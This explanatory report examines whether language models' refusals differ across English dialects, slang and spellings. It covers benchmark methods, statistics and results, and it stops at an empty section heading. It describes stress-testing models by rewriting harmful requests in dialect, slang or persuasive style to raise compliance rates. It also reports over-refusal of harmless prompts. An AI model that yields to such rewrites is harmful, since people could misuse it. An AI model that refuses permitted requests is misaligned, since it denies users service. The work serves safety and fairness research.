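# Do refusals and other safety behaviours in language models vary across English dialects and spellings?

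## Varieties of English, and how a language model comes to refuse

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies train these models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for violence or fraud, and to answer harmless ones. Most of that training is in standard English, mainly American. Users also write in African American English, Singlish, Indian English, British spelling, slang and hurried, misspelt text, and researchers have begun to test whether models treat the same request the same way in all these forms. The results are mixed, partly because researchers define dialect and refusal differently.

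### What a variety is

A variety is any regional, social or national form of a language, including the standard form. Varieties differ in grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) point out in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that these elements also define a language. The line between a dialect and a language is mostly political. Swedish and Norwegian are considered separate languages, even though their speakers generally understand each other. Most people use the name "Chinese" for both Cantonese and Mandarin, whose speakers generally do not understand each other.

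Linguists treat every dialect as rule-governed, meaning that its speakers follow consistent patterns, whether or not anyone taught them. *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, a 1997 magazine article by the linguist John Rickford, gives an example from African American English (AAE). AAE speakers often drop the last consonant of "test" or "hand" but keep the last consonant of "pant". The dropping follows a rule, although critics put it down to laziness. Speakers can drop the final consonant only if the vocal cords vibrate for both closing consonants, as in "nd", or for neither, as in "st". In "nt" the vocal cords vibrate only for the "n", so speakers keep the "t". The *Linguistics Society of America (LSA) Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue*, also from 1997, described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected labels such as "slang" and "broken English".

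Most speakers of AAE are Black Americans, though, as *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) notes, not all Black Americans speak it. Many papers call it African American Vernacular English, or AAVE. Its best-known feature is the habitual "be". "He be running" means that he is usually running, whether or not he is running now; standard English needs an adverb to express this. Outsiders can miss such meanings without noticing. Rickford gave the sentence "She bin married", with stress on "bin", to 25 Black and 25 white Americans and asked whether the woman was still married. She is, and 23 of the Black respondents answered correctly, compared with 8 of the white respondents. Language models may make similar mistakes. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model may accept "He be working"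 as valid but still explain it as a relaxed version of standard English, when it belongs to a different system of verb forms.

Singlish, or Colloquial Singapore English, grew out of contact between English, Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages. Singaporeans use it in informal settings, alongside a standard Singapore English. Singlish speakers convey much of their meaning through short particles at the end of a sentence. *Disentangling Singlish Discourse Particles with Task-Driven Representation* (Foo and Ng, 2024) discusses the example "He fainted meh?", in which "meh" adds surprise and disbelief to a plain question. Other particles are harder to define. "Lah" can signal friendliness or hostility, and when Foo and Ng trained models to group the uses of three particles by function, the models did not separate the uses of "lah".

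Indian English can put "only" after the words it emphasises, as in "I was there yesterday only", where an American would write "I was there just yesterday". Demszky, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features*, worked with 22 such features. They describe a dialect as a collection of features that tend to occur together, and each speaker uses some of them some of the time. Rickford doubted that anyone always uses every feature of African American English. A test sentence with as many dialect features as possible may therefore be unlike anything a speaker would write.

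The usual baseline in these studies is Standard American English (SAE), the form that US schools teach and most formal American writing follows. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) put "standard" in quotation marks in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* because they consider it an idealised form, modelled on writing, that no real community speaks.

### Dialect, slang, spelling and error

A request has a surface form (its wording, grammar and spelling) and a content (what it asks for). At least five things can change the surface form without changing the content, and studies often mix them.

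Dialect is the most systematic of the five because it affects grammar, while slang is a small set of new and usually short-lived words. Like every variety, AAE has slang, such as "homey" for a close friend, but it would still be AAE without it. Regional spelling changes neither grammar nor vocabulary. "Favour" and "favor" are both correct spellings of the same word, and most English-speaking countries adopted one convention or the other through British colonisation or American influence. When a writer in Nairobi or Delhi types "analyse", the spelling is neither a mistake nor a sign of dialect.

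A misspelling, by contrast, is a slip that its writer would correct. Harvey and colleagues produced misspellings mechanically, by doubling, dropping or swapping letters. They added these to prompts in a separate step after changing the dialect, so that they could see the effect of each change. The English of second-language speakers is less uniform than any of these, because it depends on the writer's first language and proficiency. It also overlaps with dialect. Many Indians learn English as a second language, but "yesterday only" is a habit that a community shares, and it does not disappear as a speaker becomes more fluent.

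Some words fit several of these descriptions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) includes "lil'" in its AAE prompt as a feature of pronunciation, the weakening of a final consonant. But Americans of every background write "lil'", it is common in slang, and a spelling checker may well mark it as an error. One way to decide whether a spelling is distinctive of AAE is to compare how often different groups use it. Blodgett and colleagues took 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation and estimated how much more likely each was in language associated with Black neighbourhoods than in other tweets. "Iont", for "I don't", was about 930 times more likely. Only "brotha" failed this test. It seems to have become widely used, and the same may be true of "lil'". Blodgett and colleagues treated these 31 spellings separately from online shortenings such as "dwn" for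 "down", which reflect no known feature of AAE speech.

The classification matters when a model's behaviour changes. The prompt with "lil'" also contained "Yo" (an informal greeting), "I'ma" (a grammatical marker of the future) and "wif" (a respelt pronunciation). If a model answers such a prompt differently, the result alone cannot show which feature caused the change.

### How a model comes to refuse

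A model learns to refuse in stages. The first is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Developers filter out some harmful material beforehand, and according to Harvey and colleagues, these filters remove a disproportionate share of text by or about minorities. A pretrained model can continue a recipe, an argument or a tweet in AAE, but it has not yet learned to consistently answer questions or refuse them.

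A model learns that habit through instruction tuning, in which developers continue its training on requests paired with good responses. Some of these pairs consist of a harmful request and a refusal.

The next stage is preference training, in which human raters compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Some developers have another model make some of these choices by following written principles. A separate model, called the reward model, learns from the choices to give any response a numerical score. In the usual method, if response A scores a and response B scores b, the estimated probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If raters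 preferred refusals over harmful help, and full answers over needless refusals, this process trains the model towards both.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model learns from examples with particular wordings and has to generalise to other wordings. It may do this well, since pretraining has already exposed it to many ways of expressing the same thing, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will.

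*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on neutral sentence templates about social groups, in English and Swahili. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the prompts in English and none in Swahili, and 61.5% of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Google's Gemini refused none in either language, which was the right response to harmless text. The researchers infer that GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English words and not to meaning, though they could not inspect the mechanism. The result shows that refusal can depend on surface form, but English and Swahili differ much more than two varieties of English do, so it remains unclear whether a change of dialect is enough to affect refusals.

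Many products add a safety filter, also called a guardrail, which is a separate classifier that flags or blocks text entering or leaving the model. The filter has its own training data, so it can fail on a variety of English that the model handles well, or the reverse. Some filters target one region. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a content moderator for Singapore and includes a glossary of Singlish, in which "sabo" means to play a prank or to sabotage, with humorous or malicious intent depending on the context. A filter without that knowledge could flag a harmless joke or miss a malicious message.

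### What can happen to a request

A refusal is a response that declines to help, directly or indirectly. In a soft refusal, the model does not do the task but states no policy against it. For example, it may ask for the full prompt. A false refusal, or over-refusal, is a refusal of a harmless request. The fulfilment rate is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives substantial help, so a higher rate is less safe. An off-target answer responds to something the user did not ask, usually because the model misunderstood.

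| Response | To a harmful request | To a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial help | Fulfilment: a failure of safety | The intended result |
| Open refusal | The intended result | False refusal |
| Soft refusal | No harmful help, but no sign that the model noticed the harm | False refusal in effect: the user has to ask again |
| Off-target answer | No harmful help, by accident | Poor service without a refusal |
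| Block by a safety filter | The filter's intended result | A false alarm, which the user experiences as a refusal |

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%, a safety filter blocked 2%, and the other 77% did not comply. The researchers judged each response by what it delivered, because a model may announce a refusal and then help anyway, or promise help and give none. About 90% of the refusals were explicit. In 39% of them the model also provided a safer alternative, and in 23% it gave no reason for declining. Counting stock refusal phrases can miss these differences. The models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, where people disagree more about what is harmful.

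Most of the refusals a study counts can be soft. Haq and Saldías asked two models to complete sentence openings from Wikipedia, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". They counted 1,743 responses as refusals, all from Google's Gemma 3. Only 38 of these openly refused on grounds of policy. The other 1,705 were soft refusals, typically requests for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías count both kinds because the user doesn't get the service in either case. This is a fair way to measure service, but it is weak evidence about safety training, since a request for the full prompt may just be a response to an incomplete sentence. They reply that 706 of the openings drew a refusal under some conditions and a completion under others. This shows that the framing of the request affected the response, but not that a safety mechanism caused the difference.

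Off-target answers can be mistaken for good behaviour. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with ordinary questions about products. Rufus failed on 6 of 108 prompts that included the verb, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" It failed on 25 of 36 prompts that left out "is", as speakers of AAE and Singlish often do, each time searching for other products instead of answering. If the question had been harmful, a response like that would have withheld the harmful help, and a careless evaluator would have counted it as caution.

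Grading schemes differ on how to score an irrelevant answer to a harmful request. Li and colleagues count it as non-compliance, in the same class as a refusal. The grading instructions in *AfriGuard* (2026), a work on safety in African languages, give it a low safety rating even if it contains nothing harmful, because the model has to show that it understood the problem. The same responses could therefore make a model look safer in dialect under one scheme and less safe under the other.

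Studies of dialect and refusal first need to show that changing the dialect shifts a model's behaviour more than rewording the same request in SAE does. They also need to test both harmful and harmless requests to show the direction of the shift. A model might help more with both, which would make it more willing in general, or help more with harmful requests and less with harmless ones, which would make it worse at telling them apart. The cause might be the pretraining text, the raters' preferences, the filter or the model misunderstanding the request, and each would need a different fix. If harmful requests succeed more often in some variety, it matters whether attackers who don't speak it can benefit by imitating it. It also matters whether people who write in that variety every day get more refusals, worse answers or weaker protection than people who write in SAE.

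## When is a request in dialect the same request?

If a model refuses a harmful request in SAE but helps with it in Singlish, the dialect may be the cause. The translation may also have changed the request's meaning, or the model may have answered differently by chance. To rule out the other two explanations, researchers need a clear measure of the effect, well-matched prompts and controls.

### Measuring the effect

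Suppose a researcher has n matched pairs of harmful requests, sends both versions of each to a model and records whether it gives substantial help. The effect of the dialect is the fulfilment rate in dialect minus the rate in the standard form, or p_D − p_S. A positive effect means the model is less safe in dialect. The same subtraction can be applied to the rate of false refusals of harmless requests, where a positive effect means people who write in the dialect get worse service.

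Any measured difference is partly due to chance, and the standard error estimates how much. For two unrelated sets of n prompts, the standard error is √(p_D(1 − p_D)/n + p_S(1 − p_S)/n). If the dialect makes no difference, the measured effect will fall within about two standard errors of zero 95% of the time.

This formula usually overstates the uncertainty for matched pairs. If a model refuses a request in SAE, it will probably refuse it in dialect too, so the two refusal rates tend to rise and fall together. The more the paired outcomes agree, the smaller the variance of the difference between the rates. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the algebra for two models that answer the same prompts, and the same algebra applies to two versions of a prompt.

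McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose outcome changes. Among n pairs, let b be the number of requests that succeed only in dialect, and c the number that succeed only in SAE. The effect is (b − c)/n, and its paired standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. If dialect makes no difference, each changed pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is twice the probability of getting at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses, capped at 1.

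The following numbers are invented. They use 440 pairs, the number of base prompts in SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests.

| Invented example | Helped in SAE | Did not help in SAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped in dialect | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| Did not help in dialect | 14 | 364 | 378 |
| Total | 44 | 396 | 440 |

The fulfilment rate is 14.1% in dialect and 10.0% in SAE, so the effect is 4.1 percentage points. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval from −0.2 to 8.4, which includes zero. The paired formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval from 1.1 to 7.1, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.011. There were 32 requests that succeeded only in dialect and 14 that succeeded only in SAE. Reporting only the 32 would make the effect look much larger than it is.

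Researchers who test many dialects or models will find some small p-values by chance. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) therefore apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. If the invented result had the smallest p-value of five dialects, its 0.011 would narrowly miss the threshold of 0.01.

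### Converting text by rule

These statistics assume that both prompts in a pair ask for the same thing. One way to produce such pairs is to apply grammatical rules to SAE text. The rules usually come from eWAVE, the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, in which linguists have rated how common 235 features are in each of 77 varieties.

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) turns 189 of these features into rules covering 50 dialects. Its program analyses a sentence's grammar, finds where a rule could apply and applies it with a probability that depends on the feature's rating: 100% for an obligatory feature, 60% for a moderately common one and 30% for a rare one. One rule for Singlish turns a passive sentence into its subject followed by "give", the person who acts and the plain verb, so "The man was scolded by his boss" becomes "The man give his boss scold". This method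 lets researchers know exactly what changed and add one feature at a time.

Native speakers checked 92 of the rules, and each was right more than 81% of the time. But if every rule is 95% accurate and errors are independent, a sentence that needs eight rules will be fully correct only 66% of the time. Speakers judged 82.7% of the whole questions converted to Chicano English to be correct, but only 66.1% of those converted to Indian English, which contained more features. Only one annotator checked urban AAE. The rules don't change vocabulary, so they produce no slang. They also follow the spellings linguists use to transcribe speech, which may differ from what speakers type.

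Rule-based text can overstate or understate an effect. Ziems and colleagues tested a question-answering model on rule-generated Indian English questions before and after speakers corrected them. The model scored 77.2 out of 100 in SAE, 70.8 on the uncorrected questions and 72.3 on the corrected ones. The uncorrected score may be lower because the rules added more features than some speakers naturally use. Lin and colleagues found the reverse in AAE. Even when they applied the rules as heavily as possible, models lost less accuracy on the resulting prompts than on prompts that AAE speakers had rewritten. The findings may differ because the corrected Indian English questions started as rule output, and so probably lacked many of the phrases that speakers would have chosen themselves.

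The density of dialect features also affects models' social judgements. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared texts of 10 to 15 words containing more than three AAE features with texts of the same length containing one. Every model tested showed significantly stronger stereotypes for the denser texts. A converter that packs too many features into a sentence could therefore overstate the bias that ordinary AAE triggers.

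### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can also do the rewriting, and it can change vocabulary as well as grammar. For *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o three examples of each dialect from eWAVE and asked it to rewrite questions from 12 existing tests. They ran Multi-VALUE on the same questions for comparison. They then removed every conversion that was too close to the original, using a cut-off of 0.7 on BLEU, which scores overlap in wording from 0 to 1.

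The table gives their figures for reading questions (BoolQ) and programming problems (HumanEval). The figures in the rows for model rewrites appear to be for GPT-4o's output, although the original caption gives a different name.

| Share of prompts | AAE | Chicano | Indian | Jamaican | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: converted by Multi-VALUE | 100% | 35.5% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
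| Reading: Multi-VALUE output removed | 19.3% | 59.3% | 5.2% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Reading: model rewrites removed | 7.6% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Programming: converted by Multi-VALUE | 100% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Programming: Multi-VALUE output removed | 10.0% | 87.1% | 76.0% | 41.4% | 92.5% |
| Programming: model rewrites removed | 84.1% | 37.2% | 84.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |

Failed conversions reduce a study's sample and probably bias it. Multi-VALUE converted only 19 of the 164 programming problems in four of the dialects. At that rate, a set of 440 harmful requests would yield 51 pairs. Failures were most common for code and for questions about passages of text, so the prompts that do convert are unlikely to be typical.

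Filtering out pairs in which the dialect version is nearly identical to the SAE version changes what a study measures. Suppose the filter removes 60% of the pairs, and the remaining pairs show an effect of 5 points. If the removed pairs would have shown no effect, the average across all pairs is only 2 points. Filtering is reasonable for testing whether a model can handle distinctive dialect, but it exaggerates the effect that speakers experience across all their requests.

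*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) controls the rewriting more closely. For each eWAVE feature, a model follows written instructions to check whether the feature fits the sentence and, if it does, apply it. A second model checks that the meaning is unchanged, and the program discards any change that fails. The resulting dialect is light, averaging about two features per prompt across regional dialects and learners' English. In one set of questions, 30% of the regional dialect versions were identical to the originals, and identical pairs make any measured effect of dialect smaller. The meaning check also doesn't ensure that the text is natural. One converted problem begins "There are 66 fishs in the fish tank", which keeps the meaning, but no speaker is likely to write it.

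Models that rewrite requests in dialect can also produce a caricature. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generating AAE used too few of its grammatical features and added stereotyped content, though in a very positive tone. A rewritten request could therefore contain little of the dialect and still change how the user comes across. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, used GPT-5.4 to rewrite image descriptions in AAE. The model turned a "dynamic jump trick" into "a sick jump trick and stuff", and an "exhausted" boy into one who was "tired as hell". The slang and the swearing are not part of AAE grammar, and either could affect a safety filter.

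The model that rewrites prompts into dialect may itself refuse harmful ones. Kim and colleagues kept only the prompts that GPT-5.4 had rewritten in all five dialects. This keeps the dialects comparable, but the dropped prompts are probably among the most plainly harmful, which other models would also be most likely to refuse.

To check for lost meaning, Kim and colleagues had a different model translate every prompt back into SAE and compared the result with the original. The scores barely differed. But the translating model may repair an unclear sentence by guessing what it meant, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the check is no substitute for native speakers. Gupta and colleagues had native speakers rate how well a sample of 120 rewrites kept the meaning. The average ratings were between 6.2 and 6.5 out of 7, depending on the dialect. A high average can still include a few bad conversions,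 which could matter because the whole effect in the invented example comes from a surplus of 18 pairs out of 440.

### Writing by speakers

Text written by native speakers is the most realistic. Lin and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems. Other AAE speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAE checked that the numbers and conditions had not changed. Rejected versions were corrected until all passed.

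Speakers also change wording in ways that no list of dialect features covers. In one problem, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up" in the AAE version. Lin and colleagues reasonably treat such phrases as part of how AAE speakers talk, but a change in the model's behaviour could then come from the grammar, the phrase or the informality. Only one person rewrote each problem, so personal habits matter too. *DrawL* (2024), a study of image generation, cautions that its prompts reflect the dialect of its lead author, a native AAE speaker who prepared them, and that speakers in other regions may write differently.

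Translating AAE into SAE can also change more than the dialect. Harvey and colleagues examined a widely used set of AAE tweets that paid workers had translated into SAE. The workers had instructions to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, which made the SAE versions more formal. They were also supposed to keep swear words, apart from one racial slur, but many removed them. In more than 10% of the pairs, the AAE tweet contained more swearing than its translation. If a model responds worse to the AAE tweets in this set, the swearing could be the reason.

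### Separating dialect from unfamiliar text

The first control is a neutral paraphrase in SAE. If paraphrasing alone raised the fulfilment rate in the invented example from 10% to 13%, the dialect's rate of 14.1% would be only about one point higher. Ideally, the same process produces both the paraphrase and the dialect version. If a model rewrote the prompts in AAE, it should also reword them in SAE, with similar length and formality, to show how much of the effect comes from the rewriting model's style.

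A paraphrase is still ordinary SAE, so it cannot show whether a model reacts to dialect or to unfamiliar text in general. To separate the two, researchers add random typos to the SAE version until it is as unusual as the dialect version. Lin and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely next words or word parts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the average was 9.4 for the SAE problems and 17.5 for the AAE ones. They added errors to the SAE problems until the perplexity passed the AAE level. The two larger of the three models solved fewer problems in AAE than in misspelt SAE of similar perplexity, so unfamiliarity did not fully explain their lower scores on AAE. These were reasoning problems, and the results may differ for refusals.

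Kim and colleagues instead matched the typos to the dialect by how much each changed the SAE prompt. They used a text encoder, which represents each prompt as a list of numbers, and took the similarity between two lists as a rough measure of how much the text had changed. They adjusted the rate of typos until the misspelt prompt was as similar to the SAE prompt as the dialect version was, and averaged the results over five random sets of typos. Subtracting the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect leaves the part that is specific to dialect.

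The subtraction is reliable only if the typo and AAE versions are well matched. Typos fall on words at random, including the words that make a request harmful. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, typos damaged both "grotesque" and "fleshy", while the AAE version left them intact. A filter may miss the misspelt version because it no longer recognises these words, and the subtraction would then count the difference as an effect of dialect. Keeping typos out of the key words would make the control fairer.

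### Errors in scoring

The simplest way to score responses is to search for stock refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that". If a model answers Singlish in Singlish, its refusals may contain none of these phrases and will then be counted as help. This mistake would be more common in dialect, and could make a model appear to refuse dialect requests less often when it doesn't.

Many researchers use another language model as a judge instead, but it can misread dialect too. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) tests whether model judges rate toxicity consistently across dialects and whether they agree with human annotators. Both tests are necessary because a judge can give the same wrong rating in every dialect.

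The effect of a judge's errors on the comparison depends on whether the error rates are equal across varieties. If the judge catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones in both varieties, the measured effect is (s − f) times the true effect. This is smaller than the true effect but in the same direction, as long as s is greater than f. If s is equal across varieties but f is 2% for SAE and 5% for dialect, a true fulfilment rate of 10% in both produces a measured effect of 2.7 points, all of it error. Showing the judge the SAE version of the request alongside both responses removes one source of this bias. Speakers of the dialect can then check a sample of the judgements.

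Rates from different judges are not comparable. On the SORRY-Bench prompts, Latif and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 3.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with one judge and 17.0% with another. The first figure also counted blocked and empty responses as safe, which made up about a fifth of the total.

A model can also respond differently to the same prompt from one run to the next. Researchers often use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word or word part, and expect identical output each time. Latif and colleagues ran one model twice on the same 436 prompts with greedy decoding, and only 63% of the responses were identical. The unsafe rate was 3.9% in one run and 3.0% in the other, a difference of four responses. Tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how the computer groups its calculations, may change one word, and the rest of the response then diverges.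 A one-point difference between dialects, measured in a single run, could easily be due to this variation.

A model's responses to the same prompt vary, and grading one response repeatedly does not reduce the error this causes. When Latif and colleagues had a judge grade saved responses five times, its verdicts were unanimous in 98.7% of cases, but newly generated responses still changed which model looked safer. Generating several responses to each prompt reduces this error but not the error from the choice of prompts, so a study of 50 requests remains small even with 100 responses to each.

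### A word with two readings

Even a good control cannot make a comparison valid if the two prompts make different requests. For example, the Singlish word "sabo" can mean either prank or sabotage. If someone asks how to sabo a colleague on his last day at work, a Singaporean may take this as a joke, while an American who recognises only "sabotage" may take it as a threat.

To make a matched pair, a researcher has to choose an SAE translation of the Singlish word, and that choice determines which mistake the researcher can find. If the translation is "prank", refusing the Singlish version looks like a false refusal caused by dialect, but if it is "sabotage", helping with the Singlish version looks like a safety failure.

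For practical purposes, two requests are the same if the same answer would satisfy both users and carry the same risk of harm. Neither translation passes this test, because each removes one of the possible meanings. "Mess with" is closer, since it can also mean anything from teasing to interference. Researchers can also add context that settles the meaning in both versions, such as a plan to fill the colleague's desk with balloons. The pair then tests how the model handles Singlish, but not how it handles the ambiguity.

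Some words are ambiguous only to outsiders. Harvey and colleagues describe a Louisiana case in which a suspect, Warren Demesme, asked the police for a "lawyer, dawg". A state Supreme Court opinion called this an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog". To an AAE speaker, "dawg" is a term of address, so "a lawyer, man" is a fair match, and a model that treats the two differently has made a mistake. "Sabo" is ambiguous to Singaporeans too, so a model that asks what the user means may be responding sensibly.

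Speakers of the dialect need to judge which meanings a word has and how likely each one is. Researchers can report results for requests with ambiguous words separately. If researchers drop these requests, the remaining pairs will match more closely in meaning, but they will lose the requests that outsiders are most likely to misread.

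## Harmful requests in dialect and slang, and whether they help an attacker

Some models help with more harmful requests when the requests come in dialect or slang. Others show no clear change, and a few help with fewer. Most of the evidence comes from dialect that a language model made up, not from dialect that people speak. In most of the models tested so far, an attacker would gain more from a persuasive request in standard English than from dialect.

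### The first broad test

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test. It has 440 harmful requests, ten on each of 44 topics. Five topics concern hate speech, 19 concern help with crimes, 15 are topics that some developers consider inappropriate, such as conspiracy theories and political campaigning, and five involve advice in fields such as law and medicine. Every request is a grammatical command in standard English.

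The researchers then made 20 new versions of each request. Six change the writing style, including one in "slang" and one in "uncommon dialects". Five add persuasion, four encode the request and five translate it into another language. GPT-4 wrote the style and persuasion versions by imitating a few examples.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) took its "uncommon dialects" category from the same earlier research. The paper describes the category as nonstandard vocabulary, grammar and syntax, meant to resemble the English of various dialect speakers or of non-native speakers. It does not refer to AAE, Singlish or any other named variety. The published example combines "mate", "ya" and dropped g's with casual substitutes for technical terms. Text like this mixes dialect, slang, respelling and learners' English, so it is hard to say which of them a model is responding to. It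 also cannot show how models treat any real community.

Xie and colleagues graded the answers with a small language model they trained on human judgements. This grader counts any answer that doesn't substantially help as a refusal, including nonsense and off-target answers, and it grades each answer against the original request instead of the dialect version.

Xie and colleagues measured 56 models on the original requests and eight of those models on the rewritten ones. The table gives the fulfilment rate on the original requests and the change for each kind of rewriting. The standard errors come from the formula for two independent samples of 440.

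| Model | Original requests | Change in "uncommon dialects" | Dialect change in standard errors | Change in slang | Change with persuasion (lowest and highest of five kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | +0.14 | 4.3 | +0.12 | +0.52 to +0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | +0.06 | 2.3 | +0.03 | +0.37 to +0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.22 | +0.03 | 1.1 | +0.05 | +0.23 to +0.38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | +0.10 | 3.0 | +0.09 | +0.27 to +0.45 |
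| Gemma 7B | 0.18 | −0.04 | −1.6 | −0.04 | +0.49 to +0.67 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.35 | −0.01 | −0.3 | −0.04 | +0.22 to +0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | +0.05 to +0.22 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.68 | +0.12 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 to +0.23 |

GPT-4o's rise of 14 percentage points is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Llama 3 8B's rise of 3 points is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. After the Holm–Bonferroni correction for eight models, the rises for GPT-4o, OpenChat and Llama 3 70B remain significant, but the rise for GPT-3.5 Turbo does not. These calculations are probably cautious, because the requests are matched pairs.

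Across the eight models, the average change was 5 points for dialect and about 1 point for slang. The slang average combines changes in both directions: the share of requests GPT-4o helped with rose 12 points, while Mistral 7B's fell 11. Mistral already helped with two thirds of the original requests, so slang could overturn few refusals. Its share may have fallen because it misunderstood some of the slang, since off-target answers count as refusals here.

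Errors by the judge could explain the small changes but probably not the large ones. Compared with human labels, across original and rewritten requests together, the judge correctly flagged 93% of the answers that helped and wrongly flagged 9% of those that did not. If it were equally accurate on answers to dialect requests, the measured effects would be about 85% of the true ones, and GPT-4o's true rise would be nearly 17 points. The judge may be less accurate on those answers, but it would have to wrongly flag about 28% of the safe ones to account for GPT-4o's whole rise. For Llama 3 8B, 12% would be enough.

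SORRY-Bench has no neutral paraphrase to serve as a control. The nearest substitute is the version in which GPT-4 turned each command into a question. GPT-4o helped with these questions only 2 points more often than with the original commands, so rewording by GPT-4 alone does not explain the 14-point rise. Another version uses technical vocabulary in otherwise standard English, and every model helped with it more often, by 8 to 19 points. That increase was larger than the dialect effect in six of the eight models and equal to it in a seventh. Plausibly, refusals depend partly on familiar wording, and any rewriting that replaces it can weaken them. If so, dialect grammar may matter little. Text that changes only the grammar, such as the rule-based conversions of Ziems and colleagues, could test this, but the benchmark contains none.

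The researchers give the dialect results for all topics combined, so the results don't show which requests the models newly helped with. GPT-4o's rise amounts to about 62 of the 440 requests. The contested and advice topics together contain 200 requests, and developers disagree about many of them. Most models answered the legal questions, for instance, and GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult content, which OpenAI's guidelines allowed. The additional help could therefore be mostly legal and medical advice, or it could include help with serious crimes.

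### Newer models

Latif and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on nine newer models and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. They used all 20 kinds of rewriting and SORRY-Bench's own judge. The table shows fulfilment rates for three commercial models and two small open ones.

| Model | Original requests | Average of six writing styles | Average of five kinds of persuasion | Highest rate for any single rewriting |
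|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 17.0% | 26.1% (slang) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 45.1% | 57.6% (persuasion) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% | 47.9% | 58.5% (persuasion) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.1% | 24.1% | 82.8% | 91.5% (persuasion) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6% | 39.0% | 88.0% | 94.4% (persuasion) |

The commercial models seem less sensitive to writing style than GPT-4o was. GPT-4o's average over the same six styles was 9.5 points above its rate on the original requests. The difference is 2.3 points for GPT-5.5, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. Latif and colleagues warn that answers to the original and rewritten requests may have been generated and judged with different settings, so differences of a point or two mean little.

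Latif and colleagues give no separate figures for dialect, and little can be inferred about it from the averages. For GPT-5.5, the dialect rate cannot be higher than the 26.1% for slang, its worst style. The other five styles, including dialect, average 17.9%, less than a point above the original rate. For Claude Opus 4.8, the published numbers are consistent with dialect raising the rate by 14 points, as it did for GPT-4o, if the other five styles each lowered it by about 2 points, though that would be surprising.

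GPT-5.5's rise under slang was 9 points, or about 3.3 standard errors if the samples are independent. It would pass a significance threshold of 0.05 divided by 20, which allows for its being the largest of 20 results. A bigger concern is the empty and blocked replies mentioned earlier, which made up 91 of GPT-5.5's 440 replies to the original requests and all counted as refusals. The model helped with about 75 of the remaining 349, or 21.5%. If every slang request had received a proper reply and the model had been no more willing to help, the measured rate would still have risen from 17.0% to 21.5%, which is half of the increase. To tell whether slang made the model more willing to help or only led to fewer empty and blocked replies, one would need to know how many slang requests got such replies.

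### Varieties with speakers

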